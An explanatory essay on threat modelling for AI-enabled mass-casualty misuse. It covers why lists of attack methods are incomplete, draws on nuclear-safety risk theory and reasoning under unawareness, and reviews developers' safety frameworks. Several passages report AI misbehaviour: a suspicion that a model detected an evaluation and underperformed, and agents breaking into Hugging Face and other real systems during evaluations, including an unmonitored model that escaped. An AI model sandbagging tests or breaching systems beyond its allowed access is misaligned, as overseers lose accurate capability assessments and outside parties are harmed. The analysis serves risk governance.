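# Threat modelling for AI-enabled mass-casualty misuse, and the limits of listing attack methods

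## Threat lists and what they are used for

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence is the deliberate use of AI by people to cause mass casualties or comparable damage. The term excludes accidents and misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people who run it. Most writing on the subject concerns two fields, offensive cyber operations and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which proposes a way to describe likely attackers more precisely, covers only these two because the literature flags them most prominently as misuse threats. Real cases have begun to appear. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic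 says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

Developers who want to know whether a new model makes mass-casualty attacks more likely usually begin by listing the attacks they have in mind. The list influences what they test and what they guard against, and therefore whether they release the model. So it is important that the list is complete, meaning that it omits nothing that contributes materially to the risk.

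In threat modelling for AI misuse, an attack method is a general way of causing mass harm. A scenario is one specific sequence that runs from an actor's intention, through the help AI gives, to the harm. Enumeration is the attempt to list all the attack methods or scenarios that an assessment should cover. A threat model combines such a list with an account of who might attack, what help they might get from AI, and where somebody could stop them. Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs play the attacker to find dangerous uses or weaknesses.

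Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the harm done, that is due to AI. Some people would attempt an attack without AI, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for common risk limits across developers, separates the baseline harm that would occur without AI from the additional harm that AI enables. Uplift also varies with the attacker. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic judged the model's uplift on chemical and biological weapons to be limited for actors who otherwise lack the ability to develop them.

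### From the list to the release decision

General risk management follows a standard order, which AI developers follow loosely. Following the international standard ISO 31000, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Assessors make the threat list at the identification stage, which the ISO vocabulary defines as the "process of finding, recognising and describing risks". They commonly record the identified risks in a risk register, and the later stages work on the risks in it.

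In the analysis, assessors judge how likely each scenario is and how much harm it would do. These judgements depend on the list of scenarios, most clearly when assessors put numbers to them. The method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first selects a set of risk scenarios, then estimates the baseline risk, the risk with AI and the total. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also starts from representative scenarios. It pairs them with indicators of AI capability, such as benchmark scores, and maps each indicator to a parameter of the risk model, so that assessors can estimate expected harm from a test score. A scenario left off the list adds zero to the total, as does one that assessors studied and found harmless, so a reader cannot tell from the total which of the two happened.

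Tests follow the same headings. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) reports evaluations under the company's catastrophic-risk framework, covering chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and misalignment. Test results then often serve as a proxy for the risk itself. Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers mostly express the risk they will accept as a capability threshold, a level of performance that triggers specific protective measures. The developers' own frameworks, and to some extent the law, determine which categories get a threshold, so a danger outside those categories has no threshold to trigger such measures.

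Threat modelling also informs the design of safeguards. In the card for GPT-5.6, published in July 2026, OpenAI reasons that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that barriers along the chain can stop an attacker who has already completed one of them. It designed those barriers from its threat modelling in cybersecurity and biology. The approach is sensible, but because the barriers are placed at the steps of the modelled attacks, an attack with different steps may encounter only some of the barriers or none.

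The release decision comes last. The Claude Opus 4.6 card of February 2026 has a chapter on this decision, with separate conclusions on autonomy, CBRN and cyber risks. Anthropic states that it deployed the model under one of its graded safety standards, "informed by the testing".

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of leaving one attack method off a threat list. Four methods exist, A to D, but the assessors listed only A, B and C. Their safeguards remove nine-tenths of the harm from each listed method. For simplicity, the example assumes they have no effect on D.

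| Method | Listed? | Expected deaths a year before safeguards (invented) | After safeguards (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 50 | 5 |
| B | yes | 20 | 2 |
| C | yes | 10 | 1 |
| D | no | 40 | 40 |
| Total the assessors see | | 80 | 8 |
| Actual total | | 120 | 48 |

If the developer's limit is 10 expected deaths a year, the assessors estimate 8 and approve the release. The actual figure is 48. Their estimates for A, B and C were right and their safeguards worked, so their only mistake was in the first step. The harm from D is the unlisted remainder, the part of the total risk that comes from scenarios not on the list. It made up a third of the risk before the safeguards and five-sixths afterwards, because reducing the risk from listed methods raises the share that comes from unlisted ones.

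In practice, an assessment may address D even if the list omits it. A barrier built against A may also hinder D, and a red-teamer looking for B may find D by chance. Ziosi and colleagues note that information from outside the company can reveal new risks and prompt another assessment. Some developers plan for this. In one framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the regular risk assessment "covers known potential risks", and experts also hold periodic workshops to look for new scenarios, followed by new tests for whatever they find. Revisiting the list helps in these cases because measuring A, B and C more precisely would not have revealed D.

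Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically enumerate misuse scenarios. Separate arguments that the threat modelling is sufficient are also rare, though Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes "Threat modeling is sufficient" among the numbered claims on which its case about misalignment rests.

### Categories, scenarios and variants

Whether a threat list is complete depends on what it lists. Its entries may be broad categories (such as CBRN or offensive cyber operations), scenarios within a category, or variants of one scenario that differ in the actor, target, timing or tools.

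A list of categories is short, and broad enough that a new method will often fall under one of them, which helps anyone allocating staff or setting policy. It is much less useful to testers, who cannot test "biological weapons" as such, only particular abilities that matter to particular scenarios. Variants are too numerous to list, and listing them all is usually unnecessary because a defence that stops one will stop similar ones. But when a variant differs in the respect on which the defence relies, omitting it is as serious as omitting a whole scenario.

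A threat list can look more complete than it is when readers assume that covering a category means covering everything within it. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development. OpenAI warned in the model's card that its tests measure specific capabilities and do not fully examine the capacity to cause biological harm, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). The category was listed and tested, but much within it could still have gone unexamined. Similarly, OpenAI is developing four representative scenarios to prepare for a model that reaches its highest level of biological capability, according to the GPT-6.2 card as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Four may well be the right number to study in detail, but they support conclusions about the whole category only to the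 extent that the omitted scenarios resemble them. Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning by Koessler and Schuett that, without empirical data, a taxonomy of risks can convey a misleading sense of completeness.

Some threat lists include categories for methods that nobody has described. Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity by devising and executing "novel strategies for cyberattacks" against hardened targets. Anthropic has a threshold, CB-2, for novel chemical and biological weapons. Assessors can usefully look for the general ability to invent such methods, but they cannot build a safeguard fitted to a particular method until somebody works out what it is.

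### Four ways a method can be missing

A method may be absent from a threat list because nobody involved thought of it. Past cases offer limited help with this, because an unprecedented event is not in any database of AI incidents. Ziosi and colleagues note that many of these databases also depend on voluntary reports, which may favour the events that drew the most public attention over the most likely or most severe ones.

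An unforeseen method is one that the assessors never conceived of, or that they dismissed as infeasible. The dismissal may have been correct at the time, but rejected ideas tend to go unrecorded, so nobody returns to them when circumstances change. Ziosi and colleagues want a risk register to document its assumptions and successive versions as well as the risks. A later team could then at least see what its predecessors ruled out, provided that they wrote the rejection down.

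A third possibility is that some specialists know of the method and the assessors do not. To the assessors this looks the same as the first case, but the remedy is different, because they need to reach the people who have the knowledge. Secrecy makes this harder, often for good reasons. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a pilot exercise in which two leading experts in pandemic science questioned a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without the usual safeguards. They used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker who lacks specialised knowledge and is looking for ideas. OpenAI kept the details within the testing group because publishing them could draw attention to dangerous insights. The public learned only the verdict that the model was weak at open-ended ideation and struggled to combine known concepts into novel scenarios. Assessors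 elsewhere therefore cannot add what those two experts know to their own lists.

The verdict is also limited to the model's inventiveness and does not address what a person might think of unaided. thezvi suspects that the model detected the evaluation and underperformed, but this is his best reading of mixed test results, and he has no direct proof.

Finally, the list may have been right when the assessors made it and become outdated when new technology, or AI itself, made another method feasible. More imagination at the original meeting would not necessarily have helped. Somebody has to review the list and know when to do it.

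### Why AI makes the problem harder

Threat lists are older than AI, and every kind of list goes out of date. Two properties of current models make the difficulty worse.

The same AI model can assist in many fields. GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI's product for life-science laboratories, has the same weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour) as GPT-6 Astra, the company's general flagship of September 2026. Infobae reports that OpenAI added no training data for the biology version and changed only what the model will answer and who may use it. OpenAI therefore treats GPT-Rosalind-6 as Critical in cybersecurity too. Assessors of a more specialised technology can invite experts from one field, but for a general-purpose model they need experts from many fields and someone who can see what an attacker could do by combining knowledge from several.

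General-purpose AI models also remove obstacles that assessors may have been counting on. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described models that design new proteins using reasoning and general-purpose code. Researchers had previously needed several specialised biology models and substantial expertise to coordinate them. The purpose is legitimate science, but assessors strike scenarios from threat lists on the grounds that they would take rare expertise with specialised tools, and such judgements now need checking more often.

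The other property is that abilities change between assessments. In cybersecurity, they changed abruptly in 2026. OpenAI had assessed its models up to and including GPT-5.6 Sol, whose card appeared in July, at its High level. In August it announced that it could no longer rule out the level above, Critical. On September 3, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) named Astra its first model at Critical. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

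Developers' official ratings have changed less for biology and chemistry. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in this domain in July 2025, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, and gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating on November 17, 2026. SecureBio's external *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found the model highly capable, with mixed changes relative to earlier models and no distinct step change. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help with non-novel chemical and biological weapons (its CB-1 level) but not as having reached CB-2. In November, it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

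A label can stay the same, though, while the capability it describes changes. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes an exercise in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on biological tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which supports Anthropic's decision. Thezvi agrees with the decision but doubts that the method would catch a sudden change in advance.

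The help a user can get from a model may change even when the model does not. On a test of biological-risk knowledge, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions, while GPT-Rosalind-6, which has identical weights, refused 9.4%. OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind-6 to organisations it has approved, so its lower refusal rate does not mean that the general public gets more help. A scenario's feasibility therefore depends on the terms of access as well as on the model. Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' safety frameworks consider such deployment conditions less systematically than they consider capability. Assessors who ruled out a scenario for one model under one access policy have reason to reassess it when either changes.

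## Whether all attack methods can be listed

Nuclear engineers faced this question in the 1970s, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them. In 1975 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the risk of reactor accidents by tracing sequences of failures and calculating their probabilities. Critics objected that nobody could trace every sequence. Kaplan and Garrick (1981) answered this objection in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*.

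### Risk as a set of triplets

According to Kaplan and Garrick, someone who asks about a risk wants to know what can happen, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. One answer is a triplet made up of a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

In "On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" (1981), Kaplan and Garrick object to the common formula "probability times consequence" because it can equate a rare catastrophe with a frequent small accident. They keep the whole set of scenarios, each with its probability and damage, and use it to draw a curve showing the probability of at least a given amount of damage. Each point on the curve is the sum of the probabilities of all scenarios with that much damage or more, so leaving out one catastrophic scenario makes the curve too low at every level of damage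 up to the catastrophe's own.

On this definition, risk depends on what the observer knows. Kaplan and Garrick mention a case in Los Angeles where some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said there was no risk in reaching into it, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Assessors are in the man's position with any attack method they have never thought of.

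Critics of the Reactor Safety Study argued that there are infinitely many possible scenarios and an analysis can list only some of them, so even careful work leaves out scenarios nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept this as a point about the method. They add one more entry, number N + 1, called "other", which makes the list logically complete because by definition it contains every scenario not listed elsewhere. They admit that this looks like a trick, but they think it improves the argument, because analysts can then ask what probability the evidence supports for "other".

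Some evidence is always available, since no scenario in that category has happened yet. If one had, the analysts would have given it its own entry. Kaplan and Garrick put this fact into Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Suppose that "other" scenarios occur independently at an unknown average rate of φ a year. The probability of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT), and the theorem gives

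p(φ | none in T years) ∝ p(φ) × e^(−φT)

where p(φ) is how plausible the analysts found each rate beforehand and ∝ means "is proportional to". The longer the record without such an event, the less plausible the high rates become.

This calculation is weaker for AI misuse than it looks. It assumes that the danger stayed much the same over the T years, but AI models now gain new abilities within months. The count of zero is also suspect, because analysts add unlisted scenarios to the list once they occur. The current "other" category therefore always has a count of zero, whether surprises happen every year or never. To tell these cases apart, analysts need to know how often events fell outside the list in use at the time. Any numerical estimate of the missing risk needs this kind of evidence.

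### Exhaustive lists and usable lists

An abstract example shows what the "other" category can and cannot do. Suppose there are two broad families of attack, A and B. Family A consists of methods A1, A2 and A3, but the assessors have never thought of A3. In family B, they know of only B1.

| List | Exhaustive? | What testers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A; other | Yes, by definition | Nothing specific, since neither entry describes an attack |
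| A1; A2; B1 | No, A3 is missing | Test for each entry |
| A1; A2; other A; B1; other | Yes, by definition | Test for A1, A2 and B1 only |

The list "A; other" covers A3, a method the assessors do not know about, because A3 belongs to family A. A3 drops out when they replace A with the methods they can name, A1 and A2. Adding "other A" restores it, but nobody can design a test for that entry. Such entries still have some use, because readers can see from them that the risk from family A may exceed the combined risk from A1 and A2, and the assessors must either estimate the difference or admit that they have no estimate.

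Splitting a method into variants can also remove a known danger from the assessment. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2018), in *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories*, warn that this can happen when analysts drop scenarios below some threshold of probability. A method with a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year stays on the list if the threshold is 1 in 5,000 (both figures are invented). If the assessors split it into ten equally likely variants, each has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and all ten are dropped even though the danger hasn't changed. Assessors can avoid the error by applying the threshold to the variants' combined probability.

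### A list as an approximation

In a later talk, *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) added a small "c" to the formula to stand for "complete", and explained that analysts want all the possible scenarios "or at least all the important ones". To look for them, he said, the analyst first writes down the success scenario, in which everything goes to plan, and treats every risk scenario as a departure from it. The analyst can then work forward from an event that starts a departure to whatever might happen next, which produces an event tree, or backward from a bad end state to whatever might have led to it, which produces a fault tree. The analyst can also start somewhere in the middle.

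Analysts who start from different points may list different scenarios. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick discussed this in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (2001), where they compared such methods with hierarchical holographic modelling, which describes a system from several overlapping viewpoints. They did not think the differences mattered in practice, but the 1981 definition of risk included the set of scenarios, so two methods applied to the same reactor would seem to give two different risks. They therefore removed the particular set from the definition and treated any list that analysts produce as an approximation to a "true" set of scenarios, which belongs to the problem whatever the method.

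Suppose one team assessing AI misuse lists methods A, B and C, and another lists A, C and E. If all of these methods are real, both lists are incomplete, because each omits a method that is on the other, and there are at least four methods in total. If both teams had listed A, B and C, they would have had less reason to doubt that the list was complete, but no proof that it was, because people with similar training tend to overlook similar things.

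A related book chapter, *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling (HHM) into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (2012), describes a way to get a complete set of risk scenarios. Each box in the diagram of the success scenario stands for actions or results that success requires, and also for all the scenarios in which one of them fails, so together the boxes cover every risk scenario. This is useful for a dam or a reactor, whose success scenario has many specified parts. The success scenario for a general-purpose AI model is little more than "nobody uses the model to kill many people", so all departures from it fall into one large box, which doesn't divide the problem into smaller parts.

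### What "complete" could mean

Whether a list can be complete depends partly on the standard. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reviewed the Reactor Safety Study and judged it "conceptually impossible" for event trees and fault trees to be complete in a mathematical sense. They asked instead for reasonable assurance that analysts had omitted only small contributions to risk, and they treated a contribution as significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more.

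In the earlier example with methods A to D, the actual total before safeguards was 1.5 times the assessors' figure, so the unlisted method D was not significant by the committee's standard. After safeguards, the actual total was six times their figure. The list was therefore good enough for estimating the risk without safeguards, but not for the release decision.

Specialists in nuclear waste have also argued about comprehensiveness. They have to judge whether an underground repository will stay safe for up to a million years, and the Finnish regulator found the scenarios for the planned repository at Olkiluoto partly lacking in "comprehensiveness". In this field, a complete analysis covers everything, and a comprehensive one covers as much as a conclusive judgement on safety requires. Tosoni and colleagues found no agreement on how much that is. In ten of the fourteen assessments they reviewed,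 experts wrote a small number of scenarios and defended them as representative. In the other four, analysts generated large samples of possible futures from probability distributions and considered the coverage sufficient if the sample was large enough.

Both approaches depend on an earlier list of the features, events and processes that can affect the repository. A larger sample does not help if the model that generates it omits an important process. Tosoni and colleagues doubt that better methods can improve this list much, and they concentrate on the scenarios. They propose calling a set of scenarios comprehensive if it covers every scenario in which some part of the system misses its performance target. In their example, analysts simulate the heaviest load on a waste canister, then lighter ones, until they reach a load that the canister withstands. They need not simulate still lighter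 loads, because a lighter load never does more damage. This saves work without changing the conclusion, but they concede that real systems may not be so orderly.

| Meaning of "complete" | What assessors would have to show | Difficulty with attack methods |
|---|---|---|
| The list includes "other" (Kaplan and Garrick) | Nothing further | Nobody can test for "other" |
| Every possible scenario is on the list | That none is absent | Nobody can check |
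| The scenarios are representative | That omitted scenarios resemble listed ones | A new method may differ in the respect that matters |
| The sample of futures is large | That it covers what the model allows | The model contains only known factors |
| Every missed performance target is covered (Tosoni and colleagues) | Which conditions defeat each safeguard | An attacker may avoid the safeguard altogether |
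| Only small contributions are missing (Lewis and colleagues) | That the unlisted remainder is small | This requires an estimate of risks nobody has described |

The standard of Lewis and colleagues is among the hardest to meet, but it is the most useful for a release decision because it concerns how much risk is missing and allows any number of trivial omissions.

Analysts leave some things out by choice, not for lack of imagination. *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences* (Garrick, 2018) still named incompleteness as the main criticism of quantitative risk analysis. But most of the omissions Garrick complained about were familiar matters, such as land contamination, recovery after an accident, several reactors failing together, and sabotage. Analysts knew how to include them and chose not to, often because the regulations did not require it.

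### The argument against enumeration

The case against a complete list of attack methods has four premises, and they do not all prove the same thing.

One reason a list of attack methods may be incomplete is that inventions create methods that did not exist when the assessors wrote it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are somewhat harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black ball mainly through luck, and it cannot put a ball back. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this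 condition, governments have limited ability to prevent individuals from doing harm and to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that some would choose destruction.

The urn is a metaphor, not evidence that a black ball exists. But the argument against enumeration requires only the weaker claim that some future invention will add a way of causing mass harm. That is hard to deny, since nobody in 1900 could have listed nuclear weapons. Any list of methods will therefore become incomplete, though the argument does not rule out a list that is complete when it is written.

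Variants also make listing difficult because they have no natural limit. Kaplan and Garrick point out that their scenarios are really categories. A "pipe break" in a reactor, for instance, covers breaks of many kinds and sizes. One entry can therefore cover infinitely many variants, and the premise matters only when two variants under one entry differ in a way that affects a safeguard. Assessors then have to split the entry, and they risk losing a method as they lost A3.

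The comparison with nuclear safety is weakest for the third premise, which concerns the attacker, because an attacker, unlike groundwater, may look for the scenario that the analysts forgot. The Reactor Safety Study, whose list started this debate, left the risk of sabotage out of its calculations. Lewis and colleagues approved, because nobody could estimate the probability of sabotage with any confidence. Kaplan describes one way of including deliberate attack, a technique called Anticipatory Failure Determination, which comes from a Russian theory of invention. Its users ask how they would make something go wrong if they wanted to. Listing attack methods then requires invention, which has no obvious end point. How much an incomplete list matters depends on what attackers do. If nearly all of them copy known methods, a list could omit many methods and still miss little of the risk.

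No test can prove that a list of attack methods is complete. Finding one new method shows that the list was incomplete, but finding none may only mean that the searchers looked in the wrong places. Tosoni and colleagues make the same point about repositories, arguing that analysts can deal only with what they can conceive of and cannot compare it with reality as a whole.

An unsuccessful search for missing entries is still some evidence that a list has no large gaps. When Lewis and colleagues wrote, the nuclear industry had several hundred reactor-years of relevant experience. Since the Reactor Safety Study was published, nobody had found a new accident sequence that would double or triple its risk estimate. Some committee members concluded that unidentified sequences might multiply the estimated risk by a small factor at most, and not by ten or more. Some had a "nagging uncertainty" that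 something would turn up. One member, Frank von Hippel, questioned whether the method could ever justify high confidence about the combined probability of known and unknown sequences in such a complex system.

Six months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a valve stuck open and leaked coolant and the operators misread the situation. The Reactor Safety Study had ranked small leaks and human error among the important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the Commission's priorities did not reflect this. The danger had already been listed, but the people responsible had not done enough about it.

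The four premises together rule out a permanent, certified list of attack methods that is detailed enough for testers to use. They do not show that the omitted methods account for much of the risk, because none of the premises addresses how likely or how harmful those methods are.

### Listing harms instead of methods

Even if a list of attack methods can never be finished, one could propose listing harms instead. Inventions change how people can cause harm, but they do not change the human body or its needs. Every attack that kills many people has to work through some physical or social mechanism that injures them or deprives them of something they need to survive. If there are only a few such mechanisms, and they change slowly, it may be possible to complete a list of harms.

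Kaplan's backward method has this form, since it starts from the end states. Bostrom also sorts vulnerabilities by their structure rather than by the invention responsible. One type covers any technology so destructive and so easy to use that a few people could devastate civilisation with it. Another covers cases where powerful states have strong incentives to use their destructive capacity. He can therefore discuss how governments would need to respond to black balls without knowing what any of them is.

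A list of attack classes can be logically exhaustive. For example, we can classify mass-casualty attacks by whether they injure people directly and whether the harm spreads by itself once it has begun. These two yes-or-no questions give four classes, and every attack belongs to exactly one of them, including attacks that depend on technology nobody has invented.

This is more useful than a single "other" category. An unforeseen method D already falls into a class on the list, so people who prepare for emergencies can plan for that class before anyone thinks of D. Hospitals treating the injured, for example, need some of the same things however the attack began. Assessors can also see when they have examined no scenario in one of the classes, and can fix that gap.

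Knowing the class of an attack method does not tell assessors how likely the method is, whether AI makes it easier, which model abilities to test, or where somebody could stop the attack. To answer those questions, they must work backward from the harm to the methods that could produce it. The number of possible methods grows as they do this, and they again face the problem of listing them all. For example, mirror life, a biological hazard that scientists publicly warned about in 2024, fitted an existing category on threat lists, but the category did not describe that particular hazard.

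The claim that there are few mechanisms of harm is also better supported for deaths than for other catastrophic misuse, which includes damage comparable to mass casualties, such as the collapse of institutions on which a society depends. Human physiology does not limit the forms such damage can take, as it limits the ways people can die, and institutions change as people reorganise them around new technology. A list of harms is therefore a reasonable basis for planning a response to mass casualties, but a weaker one for these other kinds of damage.

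### Reasoning about possibilities nobody has conceived

Whether assessors list threats by harm or by method, there will be possibilities they cannot describe. Standard decision theory does not account for these. An ideal Bayesian agent starts with a full set of possible states of the world and assigns each a probability. When it learns something, it rules out some states and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. It can discover this way that an improbable state is the actual one, but not that the actual state was missing from the set.

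In a 2013 paper on what they call "reverse Bayesianism", the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø developed a theory for agents whose set of possibilities grows. A state in their theory specifies which consequence would follow from each available act, so n acts and m consequences give mⁿ conceivable states. Suppose a developer can release or withhold a model, and recognises only the consequences "no attack" and "attack by a listed method". The developer then has 2² = 4 states to consider. Once somebody thinks of a third consequence, "attack by method D", there are 3² = 9 states.

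Karni and Vierø's rule is that the discovery leaves the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. For any two events E and F that the agent already knew about,

p_new(E) / p_new(F) = p_old(E) / p_old(F)

Ordinary Bayesian learning removes states and scales up the rest. Growing awareness adds states and scales down the old ones, which explains the name.

The table below shows the effect on assessors who ask which method an attacker would use, given that an attack occurs. All the numbers are invented.

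| Method | Before anyone thinks of D | After, under Karni and Vierø's rule | After, if D also explains the evidence for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| D | not considered | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The rule requires only that A, B and C keep the proportions 5:3:2, so the assessors have to supply the 0.20 for D from their own judgement.

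The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson deny that rationality always requires even this much. Their book *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) examines how agents should reason when they are unaware of some possibilities. In one of their counterexamples to the rule, somebody sees their partner entering a friend's house when the partner was supposed to be working, and suspects an affair. Then it occurs to them that the two may be planning a surprise party. The new possibility explains what they saw, so an affair becomes less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, even though both were old possibilities.

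The last column of the table applies this to attack methods. Suppose the assessors rated A highly because of a pattern of suspicious behaviour that D would explain equally well. Then D takes its probability entirely from A, and A is no longer more likely than B. A defender of the rule could reply that the assessors have also learned something about their evidence, and that the rule applies only to the change in awareness. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the change in awareness can be cleanly separated from what the assessors learn about their evidence. If they are right, assessors who discover an unlisted method should add a row and also reconsider the evidence for the listed methods.

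In a 2017 paper, Karni and Vierø extended their theory from what to do after a discovery to agents who suspect beforehand that they are missing something. They add a consequence that amounts to "none of the above", similar to Kaplan and Garrick's "other", and the agent takes it into account when choosing. Steele and Stefánsson agree that people can reason about their own unawareness, because they learn from experience in which situations they tend to overlook things.

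Relying on an "other" category raises several problems. Decision-makers need to know how harmful its contents are as well as how likely, and the contents are unknown. This is less of a problem for a list of mass-casualty attacks, where everything under "other" is very harmful, but the possible death tolls still vary enormously. Experience is also a poor guide to new situations, which arise each time an AI model acquires an ability that no earlier model had. And the category changes whenever the list grows. An estimate for "other" made last year included method D, but one made after the discovery of D does not, so a lower figure need not mean that the overall risk has fallen.

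The category of unlisted methods may also have no bearing on the choice. Kaplan and Garrick told critics of the Reactor Safety Study that incompleteness was no argument against building reactors, because an analysis of any alternative would be incomplete too. This is right if the unlisted risk is about the same for every option, but a developer deciding whether to release a model cannot assume that. As an invented example, the chance of a mass-casualty attack by some unlisted method might be 2% a year if the developer withholds the model and 3% if it releases it, with the attacks equally deadly. The 2% is present either way, so only the additional percentage point counts against release. The developer therefore needs to estimate only how much release would add to the unlisted risk, not the total.

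## How developers and laws choose which threats to assess

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, largely decide for themselves which threats to assess. They publish their choices in safety frameworks, which describe how a company identifies, tests for and limits catastrophic risks. Twelve companies have published one since the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, where developers promised to do so. The research group SaferAI compared all twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Nine companies monitor only two to four areas of risk, typically some combination of CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI. Most don't explain why they chose these areas over others.

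### What the four best-known frameworks list

OpenAI has the most explicit test for adding a threat. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three Tracked Categories, which cover the biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement capabilities in its system cards. A capability qualifies only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Novel" means that AI adds to the existing danger. A second list, the Research Categories, covers capabilities that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet all five criteria. It includes nuclear and radiological weapons.

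Developers have good reason to require that a danger be measurable, because a Tracked Category works through thresholds, and a threshold without a test would never trigger safeguards. But how easily testers can measure a threat has little to do with how many people it could kill. Suppose method C would cause 5 expected deaths a year and method D 40 (both numbers are invented), and testers have a good test for C but none for D. The criteria then favour C. If D is an unforeseen method, it does not even reach the Research Categories, because nobody has proposed it.

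The first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, included a process for "unknown unknowns". OpenAI described its risk categories as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised a dedicated workstream to identify and add new ones as they emerged. OpenAI dropped this commitment from the 2025 version, which SaferAI scored 0% for identifying unknown risks before release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the update as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. OpenAI still looks for unlisted threats at times, as in its pilot exercise with two pandemic experts.

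OpenAI is revising the framework again after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would extend the framework to bring together its monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment. Cybersecurity was already a Tracked Category, so the mistake was in the choice of which settings to monitor. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest, and that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped.

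Anthropic also found evidence that its models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The August announcement proposed no new threat category, and OpenAI's November card for GPT-6.2 still used the same three categories.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective July 8) sets four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training produce non-novel weapons, and the second if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop novel ones. The other two cover misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and the automation of research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, but Anthropic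 tests for cyber capabilities and reports the results.

Anthropic must cover at least these four threats in the Risk Report it publishes every three to six months, and must state the criteria it used to choose which catastrophic risks to assess. It can therefore add other threats to a report without changing the policy. But the policy leaves the criteria to Anthropic and does not require it to search for new threats. The policy also lists what outside reviewers should examine, including whether the report has enough information to assess "the identified risks". Looking for missing threats is not on the list, though reviewers could object that one is missing, because they may dispute any key claim.

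The threshold for automated research has the widest scope on Anthropic's list. Its examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, so an unforeseen method of attack could easily fall within it. For now, however, Anthropic evaluates only AI research under this threshold, partly because AI research is easier to assess than the other fields and partly because faster AI research could bring on all the other threats sooner. Weapons development in general is therefore on the list but has no evaluation of its own under this threshold.

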